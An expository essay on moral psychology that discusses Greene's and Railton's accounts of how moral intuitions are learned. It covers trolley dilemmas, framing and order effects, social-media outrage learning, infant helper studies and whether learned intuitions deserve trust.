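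When a strong feeling and a principle conflict, philosophers often look for reflective equilibrium, adjusting both their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Sceptics ask why anyone who has reasoned carefully should give way to a feeling. Cushman answers that reasoning can help people achieve their goals but can't by itself improve those goals, whereas instincts, habits and norms may contain information about what is worth wanting. However, he means improvement in biological fitness, and he leaves it to philosophers to decide whether that is the kind they want.

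Sometimes it makes more sense to ignore the feeling. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake probably won't conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous, because she can see that her instinct was wrong. Tom may similarly decide to report Anna's blackouts and still feel that he is betraying her. He could treat the feeling as a leftover from childhood, or as a sign that he should talk to her first. Cushman leaves the question of how people decide between a feeling and a principle to later work.

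## Do learned intuitions fail in unfamiliar cases?

When a feeling and a principle conflict, Greene thinks people should consider which experiences produced the feeling. Tom's unease about reporting Anna came from his experience of repeating harmless secrets, so it is a poor guide to whether he should repeat a dangerous one. Greene makes the same argument about Footbridge and uses it to challenge a common way of testing moral theories.

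### Good data and a good trainer

Greene argues that people need good data and a good trainer to learn good intuitions. Good data is experience of cases that are representative of the ones they will have to judge, and a good trainer gives feedback that matches what they value. He blames bad trainers for many moral disagreements between groups, but his objection to the intuition about Footbridge is that people learned it from bad data.

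Whether data are good depends on the task. In Greene's example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but be unprepared for ice fishing in Manitoba.

Greene compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings to explain how people can learn an intuition flexibly but be unable to change it when they make a decision. A smart camera might improve its automatic settings by tracking which photos its owner deletes, but when she takes the next picture, she has to use the settings it has or switch to manual mode. Manual mode is slower and gives her more chances to make a mistake, but it lets her adapt to a scene unlike any she has photographed before.

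Thinking longer may not help, because a strong feeling can dominate long deliberation too. Greene thinks people also need to understand how their feelings are likely to mislead them.

Shoves usually do harm, but in the Footbridge dilemma, by stipulation, a shove brings about the best possible outcome. In Greene's view, the feeling against pushing is a sensible response to ordinary shoves, but the dilemma removes the usual connection between shoving and bad outcomes. He thinks this would be true even if people had inherited the feeling, since natural selection also works by trial and error and can leave an animal unprepared for a new environment.

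### Three philosophical rats

Greene imagines three talking rats in the devaluation test, caricatures of Immanuel Kant, Aristotle and John Stuart Mill. Each is full but still feels an urge to press the lever. The Kantian rat keeps pressing and says it is his duty, which he tries to derive from pure reason. Greene calls this the "rat-a-gorical imperative", after Kant's categorical imperative. The Aristotelian rat thinks that any rat who could sit calmly in front of such a lever must have a bad character. The Millian rat notices that pressing isn't doing anyone any good and stops, though stopping makes her a little uncomfortable.

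It is easy to side with the last rat, partly because she risks nothing by ignoring her feeling, whereas someone who ignores the feeling against pushing kills a man. We also know that the rats learned to press the lever to get food, which they no longer want. It is much less clear that the reason for objecting to killing someone disappears when five others would benefit.

### Testing theories on strange cases

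Philosophers often test a moral theory by asking whether its implications for imaginary cases seem acceptable. Consequentialism, the theory that only consequences ultimately matter, tends to do badly on such tests, as does utilitarianism, the version that counts everyone's happiness equally. For example, John Rawls imagined a society that maximizes happiness by enslaving a minority, and Robert Nozick imagined a monster that gets more happiness from eating a person than the person would get from her entire life.

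Greene replies that anyone can invent such cases. A critic only has to choose an act that feels terrible because it usually has terrible results, then stipulate that this time the results are good. A utilitarian has to approve of the act because her theory is precise. Greene thinks other philosophers can more easily avoid approving of it, since Aristotle's theory is vague about particular acts and a Kantian can look for a subtler reading of her principle.

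Some of these cases are also stranger than they seem. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half her life to own a slave for the other half. If nobody would, slavery could maximize happiness only in a world where it was nothing like real slavery. People's horror at real slavery would then be a poor guide to judging that world. Greene concludes that people can't judge consequentialism fairly by their feelings about such cases. He still finds trolley dilemmas useful for studying how people think, just as psychologists learn about vision from optical illusions.

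He also sees a positive argument for consequentialism, which he describes as the result of applying model-based thinking to morality at the level of first principles. If difficult moral problems require model-based thinking, he argues, that favours consequentialism. In his view, a consequentialist can still rely on good habits instead of calculating whenever this has better results.

This positive argument is weaker than his warning about strange cases. Planning doesn't determine which outcomes a person wants, and she might plan only for her own benefit. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use people as a means also needs a model of the situation to tell whether the man's death is a means or a side effect. Planning is therefore compatible with many moral theories.

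Greene also grants that some moral intuitions may be model-based, though he expects these to be about as hard to change as habits. He can grant this and keep his warning, but it then becomes harder to treat deontological theories as products of model-free habit. If Railton is right, people refuse to push because they have a model of what kind of person could do it. Railton adds that the best attitudes for people to have might lead them to pull the lever but not to push the man. Many virtue theorists, and some utilitarians, evaluate character and attitudes before individual acts. Railton acknowledges that this may not be a decisive reason to let five people die in a single case.

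### Is "more happiness is better" an exception?

Critics sometimes reply that consequentialists rely on intuition too, because they have to start from some claim about what is good. Greene agrees that every moral judgment depends on some basic evaluation. But he thinks "more happiness is better" differs from "pushing people is wrong" because the first attaches value to a goal rather than to a type of act. He calls claims like the first "philosophical intuitions", a term he borrows from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick.

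This difference matters when circumstances change. Someone who values happiness can switch to whatever now promotes it, but she still needs a reason to be confident in the goal. If she learned to value happiness from experience, she learned it in a world where happiness usually comes with things like friendship, health and freedom. Nozick's monster separates happiness from all of these. If the strangeness of the case undermines the feeling that the monster shouldn't eat people, it also undermines her confidence that the extra happiness would make eating them right.

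Greene could accept this and say that the monster tests neither view. That would protect utilitarianism from an objection but would not give a reason to believe utilitarianism.

Ordinary experience gives people little guidance about whether saving more lives justifies killing, just as it gives them little about pushes that save lives. He might say that Footbridge is different because people have plenty of experience of wanting more lives saved, as when firefighters try to get everyone out of a burning building. But firefighters hardly ever have to kill somebody to do that.

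### Mistaken, or just unsupported?

Suppose a woman who learned to pick mushrooms in Poland sees one in Oregon that looks safe to eat. Her impression is weak evidence that it is safe, because she doesn't know which local species are poisonous. She needs another way to find out, but she shouldn't conclude that the mushroom is poisonous. Similarly, if people's experience is irrelevant to Footbridge, their feeling that pushing is wrong gives them little reason to think it is, but it doesn't follow that pushing is right.

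Greene could make a stronger argument, because Footbridge reverses the usual connection between pushing and its results. If the woman knew that the mushrooms in Oregon that look safe to her are usually poisonous, she should distrust her feeling that they are safe. The feeling against pushing would be misleading in the same way if its only use were to warn people about bad outcomes.

Deontologists deny this. They may think the man has a right not to be pushed, whoever else would benefit. The dilemma changes the results of pushing him, but he has still done nothing wrong and hasn't agreed to die. If the feeling against pushing is a response to those facts, it isn't misleading here. To call the feeling mistaken, Greene has to assume that only outcomes ultimately matter, which is what he and the deontologists disagree about. Without that assumption, he can still say that philosophers have put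 too much weight on the feeling.

Whether learned intuitions fail also depends on how a case is unfamiliar. English speakers can judge whether a sentence they have never heard is grammatical, because new sentences usually follow familiar rules. In Footbridge, some of what people have learned about pushing still applies, such as that it is frightening and that the victim will resist, but they have also learned that it does more harm than good, which no longer applies.

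### Can people adjust to a new kind of case?

Self-driving cars raise questions that few people had considered until recently. Railton asked his students whether engineers should program such cars to swerve away from five pedestrians in an emergency. Most (82%) said yes if the car would instead hit one pedestrian on a side path, but only 38% said yes if it would hit a wall and kill its rider.

At the next class, he asked whose viewpoint they had taken, and 66% said they had imagined themselves inside the car. After they saw this result, he asked again about sacrificing the rider. This time 57% said yes, and 63% said yes a week later.

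Railton thinks the students changed their minds so quickly because they were choosing a general policy and had no driver's character to judge. A gap remained between the two car cases, though. If answers about the pedestrian stayed at 82%, the gap fell from 44 percentage points to 19.

Only 33 to 37 students answered each question, not necessarily the same ones. They had also seen their classmates' answers, and the question about viewpoint hinted that they might be biased. Still, some students plausibly noticed they had been favouring themselves and corrected for it. This suggests people can quickly revise a verdict about a new kind of case. It doesn't show that their feelings changed, since a student might support the policy and still hate the thought of her own car driving her into a wall.

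Answers to Footbridge may have changed too. In one class, support for pushing rose from 41% (of 44 students) in the poll Railton took earlier in the course to 56% (of 54) by the end of term. With so few students, chance could explain this difference. Support was still well below the 85% who had accepted Switch.

### The same choice in different words

If people have little relevant experience, their answers might depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as wording. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same options differently because of the wording.

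In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions gave the number of people who would be saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When they gave the number who would die, which was 400 for the same programme, only 22% chose it.

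*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. When different people read the two descriptions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published research, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. If half of people favour an option under one description, an effect of 0.22 means roughly 60% favour it under the other.

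About 85% of the individual estimates came from Tversky and Kahneman's problem or modified versions of it, so the average is a less reliable guide to other moral judgments. David Mandel has argued that people can read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the certain programme when it is described that way.

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. By McDonald and colleagues' account, she estimated that about 80% of the intuitions in framing studies don't change with the frame. They object that the number of individuals who would change their answers can't be inferred from a difference between groups. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act under one description and 40% under another. At least 20% must be responding to the wording, but the number could be higher,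 because some people may shift the other way. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can matter even when verdicts are fairly stable, because it can change how strong an intuition is.

Some seemingly irrelevant influences on moral judgment are weaker than psychologists once thought. *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* combined 50 studies and found that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, made moral judgments only slightly harsher (0.11 standard deviations). The effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias.

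### Do philosophers do better?

McDonald and colleagues didn't compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones, so their results can't show whether unfamiliarity makes people more sensitive to wording. Philosophers provide a partial test, since many know these dilemmas well.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. For example, 62% of them accepted the principle of double effect after one order and 46% after the other.

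Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would reduce these effects. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Their average rating for pulling the lever in Switch was 3.2 (slightly good) when they saw it first, but 4.2 (slightly bad) when they had just considered a case where someone pushes or drops a person into the path of a runaway boxcar. Ratings of pushing or dropping the person changed much less, from 5.5 when that case came first to 5.2 when it came second.

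The philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else, including those who said they already had stable opinions about these cases. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effects were no smaller. Philosophers also showed a large framing effect in problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. 79% chose the risky programme when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved. However, the order of the trolley cases no longer had a clear effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% accepted it after one order and 62% after the other).

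Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that some order effects are rational. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man to his death may reasonably think more carefully about pulling the lever. A better test would ask people to rate both cases again after considering them together, and check whether the original order still affected their ratings. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the standard methods of ethics against sceptics who draw on such results, and philosophers do usually spend far longer on a case than experimental participants do.

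People's view of the push was fairly stable, while their view of the lever, which most consequentialists would pull, depended more on the order of the cases. So these results don't show that the intuition Greene distrusts, the one against pushing, is especially unreliable. Its stability isn't evidence that it's true, though, since people can be consistently wrong.

The results also cast doubt on Greene's hope that people can correct their intuitions by understanding how they work. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects appeared no less susceptible to them, though only about 65 people made that claim, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might work better, but nobody can give feedback on whether a judgment about Footbridge is correct.

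## What teaches moral intuitions: approval and punishment, or something else?

Nobody can tell philosophers whether their judgments about Footbridge are correct, but people get plenty of feedback on how they treat each other. Suppose Lena mocks a classmate's stutter. Her friends laugh, the boy looks close to tears, and Lena has often heard other children make the same joke. These experiences could teach her different things about mocking people.

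The prediction-error formula can't settle which lesson she learns, because it takes the reward as given. If the laughter is worth 5 to her and the boy's face −3, the joke brings a total reward of 2. Assuming that mocking started with a value of 0, it becomes more attractive. If his face is worth −8 to her, the total is −3, and mocking becomes less attractive. Lena's learning works equally well in both cases. To predict her intuitions, a theory has to identify her teaching signals and how much each one counts. (Whether any of them is a good guide to right and wrong is a further question.)

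The main candidates for what teaches moral intuitions are other people's approval and punishment, how common a behaviour is, and other people's distress or wellbeing, which the learner feels through empathy.

### Likes and shares

Approval is easiest to study online, where people receive it as a number. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that reward learning models originally developed for animals could account for people's behaviour in four large social media datasets. In an experiment, changing how often people were rewarded changed how long they waited before posting.

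Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether likes and shares teach people to express moral outrage. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at something a person sees as a moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program to recognize outrage using 26,000 labelled tweets, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half the users had tweeted about the confirmation of Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline that dragged a passenger off an overbooked plane.

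If the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, her outrage was expected to rise by 2–3% on the next day she tweeted. This estimate controlled for how much she tweeted overall and how much feedback her other tweets received. The effect is small but could build up over time. It was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, which makes sense if they had already learned what to expect.

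Brady and colleagues also looked for prediction errors by comparing each day's feedback with the previous week's average. Better-than-usual feedback predicted more outrage in both groups, but worse-than-usual feedback predicted less outrage only among the politically engaged users. The researchers suggest that people notice likes more easily than they notice the absence of likes.

Correlations like these can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers ran two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. For one group, nine expressed outrage, and for the other group none did. Participants then chose 30 times between posting a tweet that expressed outrage and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage usually earned more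 likes. People who had seen the feed with outrage strongly favoured outrage from their first choice. The others began by favouring neutral tweets but chose outrage more often as the likes came in.

This is good evidence that approval can teach people what to post, but weaker evidence about moral intuitions. Participants were trying to get likes, and could learn that outrage was popular without feeling outraged. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people expressed, both on Twitter and in the experiments.

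Social media and other people's opinions may also affect feelings. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* found that people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they used Twitter, though the posts they read could explain this as easily as the likes they received. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that people have stronger punitive feelings when they think others condemn the same behaviour.

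People who learn from others' outrage may overestimate it. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote their messages, and asked other people to judge this from the text. The readers thought the writers had been more outraged than the writers reported.

### What everyone else does

In the Twitter experiment, people who had seen an outraged feed chose outrage before they had received any likes themselves. They might have been copying what was common in the feed, but the outraged tweets also displayed more likes than the neutral ones, so participants could have learned from the approval that others received.

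Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of frequency more directly in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. They found that how common an observed behaviour is consistently influences how moral people judge it to be. Lindström suggests in a Karolinska Institutet announcement (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time, including attitudes towards public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute.

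Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found a similar link in how people think about norms. In a test of automatic associations, people strongly associated the concepts "common" and "moral". They also tended to infer what people should do from what people do, and the reverse, and they confused the two when recalling what they had read. Information about how common a behaviour was also influenced their own moral judgments.

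The link also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* used a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it more justified, and each person tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought were more common. The researchers had expected the link to be weaker in religious people because they can take their moral judgments from religious authorities. The survey can't show which belief comes first. People who cheat on their taxes, for example, have a motive to believe both that cheating is justified and that everybody does it.

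The heuristic that whatever people usually do is right could turn statistical learning into moral judgment, because a child who uses it can judge an act by how common it is. But she may have learned the heuristic from approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* says that norms typically appear as common patterns of behaviour maintained by social sanctions. Where that is true, doing what everyone else does also helps her avoid punishment.

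Researchers could separate the effects of frequency and approval by studying a behaviour that is common but that people condemn whenever they discover it. Suppose office workers learn that most of their colleagues secretly take printer paper home, and that anyone who gets caught loses the others' respect. If the workers then judge taking paper less harshly, frequency affects their judgement independently of approval.

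### Other people's distress

The laboratory experiments on learning to avoid harm suggest that distress can also be a teaching signal. Many participants in Fornari and colleagues' game gave up money after watching a stranger's pained face. Nobody praised them for it, though they may have cared what the experimenters thought. Railton mentions a 2014 experiment by Crockett and colleagues in which adults generally paid more to prevent a shock to a stranger than a shock to themselves.

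Brain scans suggest how another person's pain could act as a punishment. According to Railton, similar parts of the affective system become active when people receive a mild shock, imagine one, or watch someone else get one. Empathy seems to reproduce mainly the unpleasantness of the pain, not the sensation in a particular part of the body. Learning depends on the unpleasantness, so Lena doesn't need to know how it feels to stutter, as long as the boy's reaction makes her feel bad about the joke.

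The psychologist James Blair has argued that this kind of learning goes wrong in psychopathy, whose features include callousness and a lack of remorse. As Railton describes his account, people on the psychopathy spectrum have specific difficulty processing unpleasant emotional information in reinforcement learning. A child with this difficulty could see that the boy was upset but learn much less from it than Lena would. She might make the same joke the next day and be no better at predicting the harm. Railton concludes that psychopathy may be more of a learning disorder than people realize.

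Blair's account supports the view that moral learning depends on feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling comes from empathy. The people he describes also do things that harm themselves. If they learn poorly from bad experiences in general, they should learn poorly from scolding as well as from other people's tears. Better evidence for the role of empathy would come from people who respond normally to punishment and disapproval but not to others' distress. Evidence from damage to the front of the brain has the same problem. Railton reports that early damage to areas involved in imagining how things feel can seriously impair moral learning, and that dementia affecting one of these areas can reduce moral sensitivity without changing people's beliefs about right and wrong. But he expects such damage to impair prudence too.

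A child can also learn from distress in more than one way. If Lena feels what psychologists call empathic distress, she only wants to relieve her own discomfort. She can do that by apologizing to the boy or by walking away and putting him out of her mind, and walking away is easier. If she feels empathic concern, she wants him to feel better, and only the apology works. Railton cites studies in which people more prone to empathic distress were more likely to withdraw when helping would be burdensome. So a child who learned only from her own discomfort might learn to avoid people in trouble.

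Most children seem to develop concern for others early. At nine or ten months, infants start to focus less on their own distress and more on the person who is upset. By 12 to 16 months, they try to work out what is wrong, and they help without reward or encouragement.

### Hitting people and wearing pyjamas

Young children treat some of the rules that adults enforce differently from others. A four-year-old may think that wearing pyjamas to nursery is wrong only because the teacher forbids it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. If children learned morality only from adults' approval, we would expect them to treat all these rules in much the same way.

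Railton reports that children in many cultures distinguish moral rules from other rules within their first three or four years. They treat moral rules as more serious, generally applicable, concerned with harm and benefit to others, and independent of what authorities decide. They resist hurting someone even when an adult introduces a new rule that calls for it. They also console victims who show no sign of distress, so they must be able to respond to harm they infer as well as distress they see.

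Railton thinks it unlikely that most parents reward their children for distinguishing moral rules from other rules. He is probably right, but parents could still teach the distinction without meaning to. When a girl hits her brother, her father may point out that he is crying. When she wears pyjamas to nursery, her father may say only that people don't do that. She could notice that adults mention a victim in only one of these cases and infer that there are two kinds of rule. On this explanation, she learns from both disapproval and distress, because her father's scolding directs her attention to her brother's tears.

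Railton's other example is harder to explain by approval. Some children in meat-eating families become vegetarians from about age six. In a 2009 study by Karen Hussar and Paul Harris, these "independent vegetarians" were more likely than children from vegetarian families to say they avoided meat to reduce animal suffering. Nearly everyone they ate with treated eating meat as normal, and their families presumably didn't reward them for refusing it.

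These children might have found approval elsewhere, perhaps from a friend or a television programme. They might also have refused meat for some other reason and later adopted the one about suffering, as Tom did with his principle about secrets. Still, they show that a child can reach a moral view that goes against both her family's habits and her own history of eating meat. But most children who learn where meat comes from keep eating it, as one would expect if frequency and approval usually outweigh concern for animals.

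### Do babies prefer helpers?

Infants could provide a useful test, because adults have had little time to praise or punish them for how they treat others. Railton relies partly on experiments by the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues. In the best known, from 2007, infants aged six and ten months watched a puppet try to climb a steep hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for one of these two, they tended to choose the helper.

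Critics replied that the climber bounced at the top, and that infants just liked whichever puppet they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and concluded that infants' preference depends on whether the climber looks towards its goal.

The more serious problem is that other researchers have often failed to find the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat an experiment in which one puppet helps another open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither attempt reproduced the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with animated videos, following detailed advice from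 Hamlin. Half of their infants, 16 of 32, reached for the helper.

Dozens of laboratories in the ManyBabies project then repeated the hill experiment with hundreds of infants. Their report, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, concludes that the results are evidence against a preference for helpers in this experiment. The preference may be weaker than researchers had thought, develop later, or not exist.

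Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, argue that infants' preference for helpers is real, since a combined analysis of studies in different settings still finds it when the studies that failed to find it are included. In their own first experiment, 11-month-olds watched videos in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away, and the infants looked more at the helper. The evidence for a preference was weaker when a puppet acted out of character once in five times. It was mixed if the odd act came last, and there was none if the odd act came first. A puppet that helps four times and hinders once still has a much better record than one that always hinders, so an infant who kept a running average of each puppet's behaviour, as a simple learner would, should have preferred it.

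Even if infants reliably prefer helpers, the preference does not show what teaching signal, if any, produced it. Infants might be born with it, or they might have learned from their own experience that helpful people are good to have around. Preferring one puppet also does not require judging that the other did something wrong. The evidence from older children better supports Railton's claim that moral learning goes beyond approval.

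### Groups that train their members

Greene thinks approval works fairly well for moral problems within a group, which he calls "Me vs. Us". Children learn not to hit, steal, lie or break promises, and since everyone in the group benefits from these rules, the people who teach them broadly agree on them. Approval works much less well for conflicts between groups, or "Us vs. Them". Groups disagree about how much people owe each other, how harshly to punish, what to think about sex and death, and which leaders and holy books to respect. Each group rewards its members for adopting its answers, so people in different groups can learn opposite intuitions by the same process.

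This can also affect beliefs about facts. In Greene's example, people may learn that believing in climate change, or doubting it, isn't very rewarding where they live. A man whose neighbours all doubt it could lose friends by accepting the science, and he gains little from being right because his opinion won't change the climate.

Greene assumes that these differences between cultures are not genetic. If he is right, learning must produce many of them, and showing that an intuition is learned does not show that it is free of group bias. He also doubts that evolution would have made people cooperate with everyone equally, because cooperation evolved by helping groups outcompete other groups. Railton is more hopeful about strangers. He points out that hunter-gatherers often married outside their band, traded widely and sometimes moved to a different band, so they benefited from being able to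 judge whether an outsider was trustworthy.

Greene shows what bad training can do by adding a rival to Railton's story about the attorney who senses that she is losing the jury. Her client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and she asks the jurors not to let racial bias affect their verdict. In Greene's version, the prosecutor is even better than she is at sensing how jurors feel. He hints at their fears and prejudices without stating them, confuses them about the evidence, and gets an innocent man convicted. Both lawyers learned from jurors' faces what persuades people, which can include appeals to prejudice.

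### Unlearning a prejudice

If people learn prejudices from skewed experience, different experience should weaken them. Railton cites research suggesting that it can, but that putting groups in the same place isn't enough. The most effective methods have people from different groups work towards a common goal that needs contributions from each, and take each other's perspective. This can reduce implicit bias even in people who still express prejudice openly.

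Reinforcement learning suggests one reason shared work might help. A woman who expects people from another group to be unfriendly may avoid them, as the boy avoided shoving, and so never discover that she is wrong. If she has to finish a project with them, she will learn that they are friendlier than she expected.

Railton's main example is the change in attitudes towards gay people. Prejudice against them had been strong in many societies and religions for centuries, and some psychologists attributed it to an automatic, evolved disgust. Then more gay people came out, at first at great personal sacrifice, and other people discovered that they already had gay colleagues, neighbours and relatives. By 2015, support for gay marriage had risen dramatically and implicit bias had fallen, especially among the young. Railton emphasizes that people already had much of the evidence. A man who learned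 that his business partner of twenty years was gay already knew him to be honest and kind, but had never counted this as evidence about gay people.

Approval and frequency can't easily explain how this change began. The first people to be open about being gay met with disapproval, and so did many of those who defended them. Affection for particular people is a better explanation, and May prefers it too. But once attitudes started to shift, approval and frequency would have reinforced the change. Someone who had never knowingly met a gay person could have noticed that her friends no longer laughed at jokes about gay people.

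Greene finds Railton's explanation very plausible but suspects that the case of attitudes towards gay people is unusual. Gay people are regularly born into families and communities that are hostile to them, whereas a racist white couple will not unexpectedly have a black child. Greene thinks attitudes towards gay people may have changed so quickly because the conflict arose within groups as well as between them. Parents who had learned from their community to condemn gay people sometimes had a gay son whom they loved. Most prejudices against other races or nations aren't challenged at home in this way, so people can go on learning them from those they trust.

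## Does their origin in learning show that moral intuitions deserve trust?

Parents who learned to condemn gay people, and then changed their minds because of their son, got both attitudes from experience. So the fact that someone learned an intuition can't be enough to make it trustworthy. Some philosophers think it still counts in the intuition's favour. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Moral intuitions come from learning systems that respond well to evidence.
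2. Such systems tend to give reliable results.
3. So moral intuitions have some authority.

The neuroscientist John Allman and the philosopher James Woodward defended a version of this argument several years before Railton did.

### Nurses and card decks

*What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) begins with a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fairly new nurse was looking after a premature baby who seemed stable to her. She had noticed that the baby was lethargic and had a lower temperature, though still in the normal range. An experienced colleague thought the baby "just looked funny", noticed mottled skin and a rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in big trouble. The baby had early sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

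The experienced nurse had judged many babies, and tests had shown her which judgments were right. Her judgment improved, although she may not have been able to say exactly what she was looking for.

Allman and Woodward's other model is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people win or lose money by drawing cards from several decks. Some decks contain large wins but lose money overall. Most people learn to avoid these decks before they can explain why, and skin measurements show an aversion before they consciously decide to avoid them. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region behind the eyes, don't show this reaction. They keep drawing from the bad decks, sometimes even after they realize they are losing money.

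Moral feelings may carry information in the same way. American interrogation methods at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq included sexual humiliation, religious insults and threats with dogs. Some commentators dismissed this treatment as fraternity pranks. Allman and Woodward argue that the officials responsible overlooked how degrading it was and how easily it would spread beyond the cases they had authorized. They think officials who paid attention to their own revulsion would have been more likely to consider the humiliation.

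Allman and Woodward also describe a patient whose frontal brain damage had impaired her emotions from an early age. She watched a film in which a concentration camp survivor recalled promising two other boys that they would all stick together. When one boy began to limp, soldiers shot him, and his friends were too scared to protest. Most people say the survivor would feel guilt or shame, but the patient listed only pain, anger and sadness. On a scale from −5 (most unacceptable) to 5 (most acceptable), she gave the boys' conduct a 2, because "either three people would die, or just one". Allman and Woodward argue that she saw only the number of deaths and missed the promise and the friendship, though they don't claim that her verdict was wrong.

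One patient provides little evidence, and another part of their case has weakened. They cite a 2006 study in which consumers who deliberated about complicated purchases were later less satisfied than those the researchers had kept from deliberating. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the idea behind this study in a large replication and found no advantage for people distracted from deliberating.

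In a companion paper, *Moral Intuition*, Woodward and Allman (2008) claim only that intuitions "can sometimes play a legitimate role in moral decision-making". They compare an intuition to an alarm bell, which gives people a reason to look for a problem but doesn't prove that there is one. They would take John McCain's intuitions about torture more seriously than Dick Cheney's, because McCain had been tortured. They give little weight to anyone's intuitions about science-fiction cases.

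Railton is more optimistic about intuitions in general, but he agrees that they offer only defeasible support. Greene quotes his remark that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic".

### Reliable about what?

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, published in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, accepts that surprisingly sophisticated learning mechanisms produce moral intuitions. But it denies that this entitles philosophers to use their intuitions in arguments without giving reasons to trust them.

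Learning can work well and still produce misleading intuitions. Suppose Rosa screens job applicants for a manager who prefers tall men but doesn't admit it. After two years, she can tell within a minute whether he will like an applicant, and tall men strike her as strong candidates. Her intuition reliably predicts what her manager will think, but she takes it to be about who would do the job well, and it is a poor guide to that.

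The argument's second premise is therefore true only if it means that such systems become reliable about whatever their feedback depends on. To reach the conclusion, a defender also has to show that the feedback depends on right and wrong. Evidence about the brain can't show this, because Rosa's brain is working properly. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, likewise argue that psychological evidence matters more than neural evidence for deciding whether moral judgments are reliable.

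Woodward and Allman could accept most of this. They say that people can't settle doubts about an intuition just by examining it and should look for independent support. But they would tell a philosopher who finds none at first to look harder before she discards the intuition. They also reject the idea that she could ignore her intuitions and apply a moral theory directly, because most theories cover only a few features of a situation and she might never notice what she had left out.

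### What would correct a moral learner?

A chess player who trusts bad intuitions loses games, and the rules define what counts as losing. Greene cites a similar standard from Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who concluded that an intuition's quality depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

The nurse could measure how good her intuition is. Suppose tests find an infection in 20 of 100 babies, and she had felt alarmed about 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. She felt alarmed about 90% of the infected babies and 10% of the others, so by Bayes' rule her alarm multiplies the odds of infection by nine.

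To do the same for the feeling that an act is wrong, she would need to sort 100 acts into right and wrong without relying on that feeling, which she could not do with a blood test.

Experience provides feedback, but people need a moral view to interpret it. Suppose a doctor tells a dying man that he is recovering. He spends his last week cheerfully, his family thank her, and the next such lie feels easier to her. Her intuitions have improved if comfort matters most but have got worse if the man had a right to know, and his family's gratitude doesn't show which is true.

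Checking moral intuitions looks circular, because people need to know what is right to check them but rely on those same intuitions to find out what is right.

Allman and Woodward try to avoid it by pointing to skills that any plausible moral theory requires, such as predicting how other people will react and recognizing what they feel. They discuss a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain offers to free 19 captives if a traveller called Jim kills one, and threatens to kill all 20 if he refuses. Williams's readers know that the captain will keep his word. In real life, Jim would have to judge whether a man prepared to murder 20 people can be trusted, and whether the offer is meant to draw him into further crimes.

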